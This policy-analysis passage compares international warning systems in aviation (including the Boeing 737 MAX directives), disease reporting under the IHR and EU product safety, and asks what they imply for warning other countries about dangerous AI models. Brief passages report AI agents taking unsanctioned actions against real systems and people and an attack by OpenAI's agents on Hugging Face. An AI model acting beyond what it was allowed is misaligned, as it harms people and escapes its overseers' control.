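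Whether an early notice is worth its errors depends on how much time it saves and what a false one costs. Let *p* be the probability that the notice is right, *D* the number of days gained by not waiting, *h* the harm avoided for each day gained, and *C* the cost of responding to a false notice. Sending it early pays off when *pDh* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *Dh*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false notice takes up eight hours of a foreign agency's staff time, and that each day of earlier warning prevents harm equivalent to one hour of staff time. If the sender would otherwise wait 29 days, the notice is worth sending when the chance that it is right exceeds 8/37, or about 22%. If the sender could be sure within two days, the threshold rises to 80%, and it is usually better to wait. If a false notice would make hospitals switch off a system, causing a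 loss equivalent to 500 hours of staff time, the threshold is about 95% even when the warning would arrive 29 days earlier.

So a staged system works best when the sender expects a long inquiry and first asks for something easy, such as a search of server logs. It also creates extra work for the recipient. An agency that took a day and a half to notice one email could easily miss the second, which might contain the correction.

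## Which state must give the warning, and can others act without it?

In aviation, the country responsible for an aircraft's design must warn the others. Under the IHR, the duty belongs to the country with the outbreak, and under Safety Gate, to whichever country finds the dangerous product. Any of these arrangements can fail if the country that must give the warning doesn't notice the danger or doesn't want to report it. Other countries then have to decide whether to act on their own, usually with less information.

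### Why regulators rely on the State of Design

Under Annex 8, the State of Design must pass on any generally applicable information that it "has found necessary" for the safe operation of the aircraft. ICAO's *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), a paper Brazil presented to the aviation agency's Assembly, notes that this duty covers mandatory information, usually issued as airworthiness directives, but not the manufacturer's other manuals and bulletins. Airlines get those documents under commercial contracts, even where their own country's law requires airlines to follow them.

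The words "has found necessary" also limit the duty, since a State of Design does not have to send anything until it concludes that a danger calls for action.

Each State of Registry may assess a foreign directive for itself, but many don't. EASA's *ED Decision 02/2003* (2003) made directives from a non-European State of Design apply automatically to aircraft imported into the EU, unless the agency decided otherwise before the directive took effect. EASA's stated reason was that importing countries commonly rely on the State of Design to detect unsafe conditions first. A 2019 decision keeps the rule, according to EASA's *FAQ n.19480*, and the agency can still depart from a foreign directive or refuse to adopt it.

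Australia has done much the same since October 2009. Operators there must follow the State of Design's directives and watch for new ones themselves, according to *Airworthiness directives* (2019), guidance from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). CASA recommends checking at least every four weeks and tries to forward urgent directives.

This trust is mostly sensible, because the designer's regulator has the test data and hears about faults from the worldwide fleet. A fresh review in every country would also have taken days that airlines didn't have when Airbus found the A320 software fault. But the trust extends to decisions not to issue a directive. CASA treats such a decision by the State of Design as "significant and instructive", and normally departs from it only because of local circumstances or because it has reason to believe that the State of Design has not dealt with the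 danger.

Such a reason can be hard to find. A country with a few dozen aircraft of a type sees few of that type's faults, and the evidence doesn't always reach the designer's regulator. When a foreign regulator asks operators in a directive to report what they find, Australian operators report to CASA, which passes the findings on if it thinks that necessary.

### The first 737 MAX crash and the directive

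The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when the State of Design makes a mistake. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but relies largely on their own documents.

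The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Its new Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed, so most pilots did not know that the system existed.

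On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counteract it. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7. It listed warning signs and told pilots to use an existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", a fault in which the tail surface that controls pitch moves without a command. FAA engineers had mentioned MCAS in a draft, but the agency removed the reference. It later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency.

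Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". Pilots still did not properly understand what MCAS did, and the signs of its failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the directive, after many of them had asked.

Under EASA's rule, the American directive applied in Europe as well, omission included.

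### An estimate of 15 crashes

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, if pilots had the directive but Boeing never fixed the software. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years. An internal review board saw the figures on December 11. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The committee could not establish which of the agency's leaders knew about the estimate.

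A rough calculation suggests how officials could have thought the decision acceptable, though it looks reckless in hindsight. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years (years of flying by a single aircraft). Even at the 387 aircraft it reached by March, the fleet would have flown only about 240 aircraft-years between mid-December and the end of July. The chance of another crash before the fix would then have been about 240/9,600, or 2.5%.

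That figure depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If one in 10 failed, the estimated risk would be ten times as high. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test pilot's response.

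A foreign regulator with the estimate could have questioned that assumption or decided that 2.5% was too high. With only the directive, it had instructions for pilots but could not tell how much danger the FAA thought remained.

### The cockpit alert that did not work

Boeing had also kept quiet about a broken cockpit alert on the 737 MAX. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, and an alert called AOA Disagree was supposed to appear on the flight display when their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was a standard feature, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display, which was fewer than one in five.

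Boeing discovered this in August 2017, three months after the aircraft entered service, and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. A Boeing employee authorized to act on the FAA's behalf agreed to the delay. The company prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

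Boeing and the FAA said the alert was not critical to safety, and it would not have stopped MCAS. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts its absence as one of three missed chances to find the bad sensor before flight 610, because the crew of the previous flight might have seen the alert and told the mechanics.

The State of Design could not warn other countries about what Boeing had not told it, or about what a Boeing employee had approved on its behalf. Countries that trusted the FAA were therefore also trusting Boeing.

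### The second crash, and who grounded the aircraft first

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Less than a month earlier, the FAA's head of safety had described the Lion Air accident to members of Congress as a "one-off".

| Date in March 2019 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China | Issues the first national order to ground the aircraft |
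| 11 | FAA | Notifies other countries that it sees no grounds for action |
| By the 12th | Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Malaysia, Singapore and others | Ground or suspend it |
| 12, 3 p.m. Washington time | EASA | Suspends all 737 MAX flights in Europe |
| 12, 6:10 p.m. | FAA | States that it has "no basis" for a grounding |
| 13 | Canada | Grounds it, a few hours before the United States |
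| 13, 3 p.m. | FAA | Grounds it |

EASA's directives normally cite any foreign directive they follow. EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) lists "None". EASA also barred foreign airlines from flying the aircraft commercially into, within or out of the EU.

These authorities had little evidence that the FAA lacked. More than one cited the Lion Air crash, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and EASA called its own decision precautionary. They were willing to keep the aircraft grounded until they had more data, whereas the FAA wanted data before grounding it. On the evening of March 12, the FAA said that no other authority had given it data that would justify action. It changed its mind the next day, after Boeing showed it how closely the paths of the two flights matched and told it about a part found in the wreckage.

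The FAA's approach has some merit, since grounding every aircraft type after every crash would do a lot of harm for little benefit. But the FAA's own estimate implied that a second crash within five months was very unlikely, so the second crash was a good reason to doubt the estimate.

Automatic adoption continued after the groundings. In December 2019, nine months later, CASA added its explanation of why it trusts the State of Design. CASA is also reconsidering its own old directives, many of which the State of Design does not support, in its *Review of legacy airworthiness directives unique to Australia*. Trust in the aircraft itself took longer to return. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, EASA waited until January 2021 after its own review, and Chinese airlines did not fly passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023.

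So other countries used their freedom to act alone within two days of the second crash. They already had the legal power to ground the aircraft before then, but they lacked the facts that would have made them want to.

### Disease: the affected country notifies, and WHO may ask

Under the IHR, a country must notify WHO of events in its own territory, wherever the disease came from. That country has the patients and samples, and nobody else can inspect its hospitals without permission. It also stands to lose trade and tourists when the news comes out.

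The IHR therefore give WHO some ways to act when a government stays silent. WHO can learn of a risk from the press or from other countries. Countries that find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveler arriving at their airport, should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. When WHO asks the affected country to verify a report, it must also offer to help assess the event. If the country refuses that help and the risk is serious enough, Article 10 lets WHO share what it knows with other governments anyway.

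WHO did something like this in September 2019, after hearing unofficially of suspected Ebola cases in Tanzania. The government reported that there was no Ebola but would not share clinical details or send samples for a second test. WHO published a notice that described the reports and listed the information and samples it had requested but not received. Readers could judge the evidence for themselves, but WHO could not confirm whether the cases were Ebola, because it has no right to enter a country and take samples.

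Countries may also go further than WHO recommends. Under Article 43, their extra measures must be based on scientific principles and evidence, and must not restrict travel and trade more than reasonable alternatives would. A country that turns travelers or goods away, or holds them for more than 24 hours, must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours of starting the measure. WHO can ask the country to reconsider.

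Governments face no penalty for ignoring these conditions, and in 2020 most restricted travel regardless of WHO's advice. But the duty to give reasons would be useful even without a penalty. If China and Singapore had been required to explain their groundings to the FAA in writing, the FAA would at least have had to answer the argument that the two crashes looked alike.

### The 2024 amendments, the rejections and the American exit

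The World Health Assembly amended the IHR in June 2024, but the affected country must still notify WHO, and WHO may still seek information from other sources. The best-known change is a new, higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments also require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the IHR. They set up a committee to help countries carry out the rules and add commitments on financing and on fair access to medicines and vaccines.

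Amendments to the IHR bind every party that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected a set of amendments in July 2025, and Italy and Israel also rejected them. The American government argued that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. This seems inconsistent with the text, which still defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding.

A country that rejects amendments remains bound by the earlier version. This makes little difference to warnings, because both versions require countries to notify WHO and answer its questions. It would matter later, during the response, because a "pandemic emergency" would have no formal meaning for some of the countries that needed to respond.

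The United States has taken the bigger step of leaving WHO altogether. A country can be a party to the IHR without belonging to WHO, as Liechtenstein is, so leaving WHO does not obviously end a country's participation in the IHR, although the American administration says it does. In practice, the legal position may matter less than whether a government considers itself bound. One that does not can still send warnings, but it will choose which ones to send.

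Counting members is a poor way to measure the damage when a country leaves a warning system. If each of 196 countries can warn all the others, one departure removes about 1% of the possible links. For disease, that may be a fair first estimate of the damage, since outbreaks can start anywhere. In a warning system for AI, the departure of the United States could remove most of the useful warnings, even if every remaining member kept its contact point staffed around the clock.

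### Products: the country that finds the danger sends the alert

If a German inspector buys a toy made in Shenzhen and finds that a small part comes off, Germany sends the Safety Gate notification without waiting for China to judge the toy. This works because the inspector has the toy and any competent laboratory can repeat the test.

The authority also needs someone it can give orders to. EU law therefore generally forbids selling a consumer product unless a business established in the EU, such as the manufacturer's representative or the importer, is responsible for it. Similarly, the AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there before offering a general-purpose model, although open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

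The EU also alerts the state where a dangerous product was made, because stopping sales in Europe doesn't change what the factory makes. Since 2006, the European Commission has sent Chinese authorities information about dangerous products made in China. The authorities look for the manufacturer or exporter, act where they can and report back. Often they can't find the company, because the notification doesn't identify it or because it has closed.

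The European Commission and Canada's health department agreed in 2018 to exchange information on dangerous consumer products, with safeguards for confidential details. EU law allows similar exchanges with other countries, but taking part doesn't make a country a member of Safety Gate. Britain had been an active member, but it lost access to the confidential part of the network when it left the single market at the end of 2020, except where Northern Ireland is concerned.

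China's arrangement is the most interesting precedent for AI because the receiving state warns the maker's home state and asks it for an answer. The arrangement is based on the assumption that the receiving state may know something the home state doesn't.

### Most leading AI developers have one of two home states

The most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions it lists were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Duties to report incidents come mostly from older laws and fall on the businesses that use or sell an AI system. These businesses may not know what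 went wrong inside the model.

These countries resemble a State of Registry that has never seen the type certificate. They can restrict what hospitals and banks do with a model, much as Australia can ground an aircraft, but they depend on someone else to find out whether the model is safe. Some might also get less information than others. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can cheaply supply full documentation to European customers and the bare minimum elsewhere, because the model stays the same.

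An aviation-style duty would make the United States and China responsible for most warnings, but neither seems eager to give them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper from March, argues that both countries put national advantage ahead of cooperation. In their view, the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through international agreements, and China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The US government has since asked companies for immediate disclosure, but to its own officials.

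A warning needn't include a model's weights, so China's objection to inspection may not extend to alerts. But even a short alert can reveal sensitive information. If American testers learned that a model could break into the control systems of water plants, announcing it would show attackers what to try and rivals how far the developer had got. American agencies might also want to use the same weaknesses. The developer may regard the test method and the logs as trade secrets.

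Some of these concerns are reasonable, but they will be strongest when the capability is most dangerous, which is when other countries most need the warning. The FAA left MCAS out of its directive only because it worried about confusing pilots, and the directive failed to explain the danger. An AI home state would have stronger reasons to withhold information, because it could also have secrets to protect.

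Private firms hold most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, so a home state can warn only about what it has learned from them or found out itself. Boeing did not disclose the broken alert for over a year, even though aviation has certification, inspectors and decades of reporting law, and no AI developer faces anything comparable.

### Who answers for an open-weight model?

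When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer's home state at least has a company to question. An open-weight model can involve several states. For example, a programmer in Germany could remove the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model, an American platform could host the modified version, and someone in Brazil could use it to attack a bank in Kenya.

Each country has part of the information or authority needed to respond. China can ask the developer whether the original model has the same weakness, but the developer has no record of what anyone did with a copy. Germany has authority over the programmer, if anyone can identify him. The American platform may know how many people downloaded the modified version and can put a warning on that version's page. Brazil can arrest the attacker. Kenya has the evidence of the attack, but at first it probably won't know that the other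 four countries are involved.

Aviation has partly solved this problem for modified aircraft. An engine or an approved modification can have a different State of Design from the aircraft itself, and CASA expects operators to follow the directives for every part. By the same logic, China would be responsible for warnings about the original weights and Germany for warnings about the changes. But an aircraft modification must be approved before it flies, which leaves a record of who is responsible for it, while anyone can anonymously modify a downloaded model and pass it on.

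The duty to warn about faults in the original weights should still fall on the developer's home state, which can require tests before release and knows whom to ask. After release, that advantage shrinks quickly because nobody can recall the copies and the developer can't see them running. Later discoveries will come from victims, researchers and security agencies in other countries. If Kenya had to identify the responsible state before it could warn anyone, the attacker would have time to target other banks.

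### The home state or the discoverer

The two serious AI breaches of mid-2026 differ in who could have given the first warning. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, but Australian testers did not confirm the weakness until September 15. If OpenAI had been required to tell the US government within 72 hours, a duty on the US, as the company's home state, to warn other countries could have produced an alert about a month before Australia could have sent one. In the Hugging Face case, the victim discovered the attack and announced it on July 16, though it did not know whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

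Governments can also discover problems through their own testing. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems or people. The institute published its account in July 2026. If only the home state had been allowed to issue warnings, Britain would have had to wait for the United States to report what British testers had seen.

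The case for allowing many senders is partly arithmetic. Let *h* be the chance that the home state warns others about a real danger, and suppose that *n* other countries each have a chance *q* of finding it and sending an alert. If they act independently, the chance that at least one warning goes out is

1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

In an invented example, if the home state has a 60% chance of spotting a danger and 20 other states each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 86%. The real gain from adding the other states would be smaller, because countries that use the same tests and read the same news tend to miss the same things.

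False alarms multiply in the same way. If each of the 20 countries has a 2% chance of mistaking a given harmless event for a dangerous one, there is a 33% chance that at least one sends a mistaken alert. A foreign government often sees only the outward effects of an incident. It may blame the wrong model, or mistake a badly configured server for a rogue agent. The home state can compel the developer to check its logs, so it is much better placed than anyone else to confirm or correct an alert.

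Placing the duty to warn on the discoverer also has political weaknesses. A spy agency that learns of a dangerous capability may say nothing to protect its source. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that many poorer countries depend on the United States or China for AI technology. These countries may be slow to accuse American or Chinese companies in public. When everyone has a duty to warn, each may also assume that someone else already has.

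The evidence favors putting different duties on the home state and the discoverer. The home state should have to warn about what it learns from its developers, because often nobody else can know. The discoverer should have to pass on what it has observed, without having to prove the cause. The home state should then have to answer within a fixed time, as a country must answer WHO within 24 hours, though the answer might only be that the developer is still checking.

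A reluctant home state could still be dishonest under such a duty. But Tanzania's silence was informative because WHO had asked a specific question and could publish that it had received no answer. If a home state similarly failed to answer a question about a model, other governments could restrict the model in their own hospitals and ministries and explain why, without treating the silence as a sign that the model was safe.

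## Why do governments withhold warnings?

Almost as soon as a government announces a dangerous outbreak, tourists cancel trips, neighboring countries stop buying its food, and ministers have to explain what went wrong. Most of the benefit goes to people in other countries, who gain time to prepare and don't have to compensate the country that warned them. Even a competent, well-informed government may therefore withhold a warning.

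The international system for reporting disease grew out of the first international sanitary conference, which met in 1851 to discuss cholera. According to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*, the system rested on a bargain in which countries would notify others of disease early, and the others would limit the harm that their health measures did to trade. The second commitment is the weaker one. Worsnop (2017) points out in *Provoking Barriers* that governments cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive restrictions once an outbreak is public, so a government that discovers one has a reason to hide it.

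### Cholera, SARS and Omicron

From 1951, WHO's rules required countries to notify it of cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours, but WHO could not enforce this. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) explains that governments often stayed silent because they feared unwarranted reactions against travel and trade. By the 1970s the surveillance system was "moribund", according to the Transparency Policy Project. Even today, governments usually report a few hundred thousand cholera cases a year, while estimates run to millions. Much of that gap is due to a lack of laboratories, and it is not known how much is due to fear of harm to travel and trade.

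Peru's experience shows what the silent governments feared. When it reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbors immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007). Disputes over cholera in Peru, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire led WHO's members to begin revising the IHR in 1995, as *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions* recounts, but the revision then stalled for years.

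In November 2002, health authorities in China's Guangdong province told Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia, later identified as SARS. On November 27, a Canadian system that scans online news for WHO picked up signs of an influenza outbreak in southern China. WHO asked for details, but the Chinese government dismissed the request, according to Ge (2025) in *Empowered by Information*. After a series of Hong Kong media reports, WHO asked again on February 10, 2003. China then confirmed the outbreak but stressed that it was under control.

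Later that month a doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, some of whom carried the virus to other countries. China did not let WHO's teams into Guangdong until early April. That month a Chinese military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than officials admitted. On April 20 the government raised its count for Beijing from 37 cases to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor.

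SARS infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* notes that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests. These figures combine losses from the disease with losses from the news about it, so they overstate what China could have hoped to save by keeping quiet. The attempt also failed badly, since the news came out anyway and the outbreak was larger by then.

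In November 2021, South African scientists identified a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, and their government reported it to WHO on November 24. WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had suspended flights from six southern African countries, and the United States soon barred most travelers from eight. When the United States announced its ban, only two of those eight countries had confirmed a case. Belgium and Israel also had cases but were not on the list. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's announcement. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other governments were punishing the country for being good at sequencing viruses.

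### When disclosure pays

A simple model captures the choice. Let *C* be what a government loses by disclosing a danger, *q* the chance that somebody else exposes it if the government stays silent, and *P* the extra loss from being caught. *P* includes the restrictions the government was trying to avoid, plus the distrust that follows a cover-up. A government that cares only about its own losses discloses when

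*C* < *qP*.

In the invented example below, a government that discloses a problem loses 100 from the restrictions that follow. If it stays silent, it has a 30% chance of being exposed, in which case it faces the same restrictions and loses another 100 from damaged trust.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | Silence |
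| Independent detection doubles the chance of exposure | 100 | 0.6 × 200 = 120 | Disclosure |
| Other countries halve their restrictions, but only for countries that disclose | 50 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | Disclosure |
| Other countries halve their restrictions for everyone | 50 | 0.3 × 150 = 45 | Silence |
| Countries that disclose receive aid worth 50 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | Disclosure |

Any of the three remedies can change the decision here, but limits on restrictions work only if countries that report honestly are treated better than those caught concealing. A rule that protects both groups also reduces what a country loses if its concealment is discovered. The IHR's limits on trade and travel measures don't distinguish between the two.

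The model leaves out the harm that a disease does at home, which gives a government a reason to ask for help. Malani and Laxminarayan include this harm in their own model. In it, a country reports an outbreak if sanctions would hurt it less than the deaths that outside medical help would prevent. The country also chooses how hard to look for outbreaks. If it expects to stay quiet about them, it has little reason to build a good surveillance system, so the incentive to conceal can weaken detection years before an outbreak.

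### Does fear of restrictions delay warnings?

*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) tested whether countries report outbreaks slowly because they are unwilling, as well as unable, to report them faster, using data on how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Delays were longer in countries more exposed to trade and in those with more domestic political opposition, according to a passage from the paper in BASIS Independent's *Week 11* (2025), a student's research blog. Both results fit the idea that governments hesitate to report when they have more to lose.

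However, exposure to trade measures what a country could lose, so the finding doesn't show that a country already hit by a travel ban reports its next outbreak more slowly. Data on reporting delays also exclude outbreaks that nobody reported, so they miss the most successful concealments. And countries that trade a lot differ from others in many ways that could affect their health ministries.

A study of meningitis in Africa comes closer to a real experiment, because countries' incentives to report cases changed twice. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, at $55 a dose, and reportedly concentrated on travelers from countries where the disease was common. This gave countries a reason not to report cases. From 1996 they had a reason to report them, because a new international program supplied subsidized vaccine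 to countries that could show their cases had crossed an epidemic threshold.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tracked whether each of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases in a given year from 1980 to 2002. Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once vaccine was on offer, it rose by about six points a year relative to that trend. Reporting of measles, which neither policy affected, did not change significantly in either period.

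The drop after 1988 came mostly from countries outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. A sudden claim to have no meningitis would not have been believable from a government inside the belt. In the model, such a government was already likely to be found out, so greater harm from disclosure had less effect on whether it reported outbreaks.

The evidence is better for the reward than for the punishment. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a control, the Saudi effect shrank to about three points and was only marginally significant, while the vaccine effect persisted. WHO also introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis along with the vaccine program, which may explain part of the rise. But that method should have increased reporting most inside the belt, and reporting rose more outside it. The study counts reports, not outbreaks,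 so it cannot rule out every other explanation.

Other evidence is harder to explain by incentives. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study from January 2026, field epidemiologists still describe shortages of staff, tests and money as major obstacles, alongside political and bureaucratic ones. Think Global Health's *Pandemic Prevention Begins Home* explains that reporting often starts with a farmer or a nurse, and local pressures can stop the news before it reaches the capital. From abroad, a health ministry that never heard about an outbreak looks the same as one that is hiding it. The review *Barriers and facilitators of infectious disease outbreak reporting* found more qualitative studies than any other kind, so researchers know many reasons for silence but have little idea how much each contributes.

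Some governments also keep disclosing after others punish them. In early 2022 South African scientists promptly announced two more Omicron variants, BA.4 and BA.5. The countries affected by the 2026 Ebola emergency quickly sequenced the virus and shared the results worldwide, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Mother Nature Is Screaming*. They did so despite facing travel bans that WHO's expert committee had advised against. Scientists often want to publish, and a government with an active research community may find it hard to stop them. These countries also needed vaccines and treatments, which researchers could not develop without the data.

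### What unofficial sources achieved

WHO had its first hint of SARS within weeks in 2002, but its main problem was that it lacked the authority to use such information. Before the International Health Regulations were reformed, it could not normally warn other countries about an outbreak that the affected government refused to confirm. In *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, Baker and Fidler (2006) argued that access to unofficial sources would reduce the incentive to hide outbreaks. WHO has come to rely on these sources. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* reports that most WHO outbreak investigations in the years before its publication began with an unofficial report.

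Ge tested whether the reform made governments more forthcoming. Ge predicted that the threat of exposure would matter most to politically isolated countries, because other countries restrict travel from them more readily and help them less. Ge counted the outbreak notices that WHO published about 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, and measured isolation by how much a country's United Nations votes differed from those of the United States.

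After the reform, notices about isolated countries rose relative to notices about America's friends. In the simplest analysis, each extra point of distance on the voting scale went with roughly 8% more notices (strictly, an 8% rise in one plus the number of notices). When Ge allowed for each country's own trend over time, the figure was about 38%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction is consistent. It is also small in absolute terms, since the average country had only one notice a year. Countries distant from China or Russia showed no similar increase.

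Notices are an imperfect measure of openness, because WHO chooses which ones to publish. Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026), in *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, warn researchers that the notices are not a complete record of the world's outbreaks. More notices after the reform could also mean that WHO had become bolder about publishing. Ge checked this by removing the notices with no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. The effect of the new rules is harder to separate from the shock of SARS. Ge dates the change to 2005, two years before the rules took legal effect, partly because governments had already learned from SARS that WHO might go public without them.

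A free press seems to help in the same way as WHO's scanning system. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links the internet and a free press to shorter delays, and *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* finds an association between reporting timeliness and civil liberties. Neither study proves that press freedom causes faster reporting, since freer countries often also have better hospitals and laboratories.

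Better detection can also discourage disclosure, according to Malani and Laxminarayan. Trading partners sometimes restrict trade with a country that has reported nothing, because they suspect it has missed an outbreak. These restrictions encourage disclosure, since a government that is already losing trade has less to lose by reporting an outbreak. If the country gets a much more accurate test, its partners are more alarmed by a positive result and punish it more severely, but they are also more reassured by silence and relax their restrictions. The country then has more to lose by disclosing, so it may report less and put less effort into detecting outbreaks. The model predicts a similar effect from more reliable rumors, but a weaker one, because a credible rumor also brings restrictions on a country that stays silent. These predictions are theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured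 the effects. They apply best to information the government can withhold, such as test results, rather than newspaper stories.

### Limits on restrictions, and help for those who come forward

Appeals against unjustified restrictions have the weakest record. Worsnop found that close to 25% of countries defied WHO's advice against restrictions during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. WHO's declaration of an emergency may prompt restrictions by frightening the public, to whom politicians must answer. Ge notes some evidence that WHO's advice reduces voters' support for bans, but leaders of countries with weak health systems may impose them anyway to show that they are doing something. Ge also found that during the Covid-19 pandemic, countries imposed stricter travel bans on countries they disagreed with politically, while distance and economic ties had little effect.

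Even if every government complied fully with the IHR, countries that report outbreaks would still bear some of the cost, because the IHR do not bind airlines, importers or tourists. Tourism fell across Africa after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, including in countries thousands of miles from any case.

Asking importers to narrow their restrictions looks more promising than asking them to impose none. During the bird flu outbreak that began in the United States in 2022, some importers stopped buying poultry from an entire state and others only from the affected county. State-level bans were associated with a 60% fall in the value of exports and county-level bans with a 16% fall, according to *The impact of HPAI trade restrictions on U.S. poultry exports in 2022–23*. The study did not examine whether farmers or officials disclosed more as a result. But a difference that large in *C* would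 change many decisions in the model, and importers may accept narrower restrictions more readily than none.

The evidence is strongest for helping countries that disclose outbreaks, thanks to the meningitis vaccine program. By 2014 it had delivered close to 30 million doses, and Laxminarayan and colleagues report that similar stockpiles improved the reporting of yellow fever. The program gave governments doses they badly needed during an outbreak, and it asked for case numbers first, which discouraged false claims. WHO cannot fund such programs for every disease on its own. Voluntary contributions make up most of its budget, and by Ge's figures it can freely decide how to spend only 3.9% of them. Other funders therefore have to commit money before an outbreak.

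*Scared to Share* (Carnegie and Carson, 2023) proposes another approach, letting governments share sensitive information in confidence. This would make disclosure less damaging by keeping the news from tourists and markets. It would also leave the public dependent on officials who have promised to keep the information secret.

### What an AI home state stands to lose

A country that is home to an AI developer would share some of Peru's fears. Customers can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon, and governments have already banned models. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. A warning about one model could also damage trust in the country's other products.

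Warning others about a danger can mean losing a source of intelligence, a loss health ministries rarely face. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows for more than five years, and told the company only after someone had stolen the agency's tools. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers in about 150 countries, including those of British hospitals. An agency that learned an AI model was good at finding such flaws would also be tempted to keep quiet, and it could have many flaws to use instead of one. A detailed warning could also help a rival developer reproduce the skill.

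The United States and China, the two main home states, may also stay silent because of their relations with each other, possibly for reasons unrelated to the incident. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. They add that American officials may worry that China would demand concessions for joining an AI channel. They propose a voluntary channel for technical facts, limited to dangers that both countries share, such as criminals stealing a model.

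A voluntary channel would probably work where both governments gain from talking. But it doesn't change *C*, *q* or *P* much, so a government that expects to lose by disclosing would still keep quiet.

Ge's results suggest that China would also have more to fear from exposure than the United States. Many countries depend on American models and would hurt themselves by banning them, so the United States could expect fairly mild treatment. China could expect harsher restrictions, at least from America's allies. An international body with WHO's power to publish might therefore put more pressure on China, and Chinese negotiators would surely notice this.

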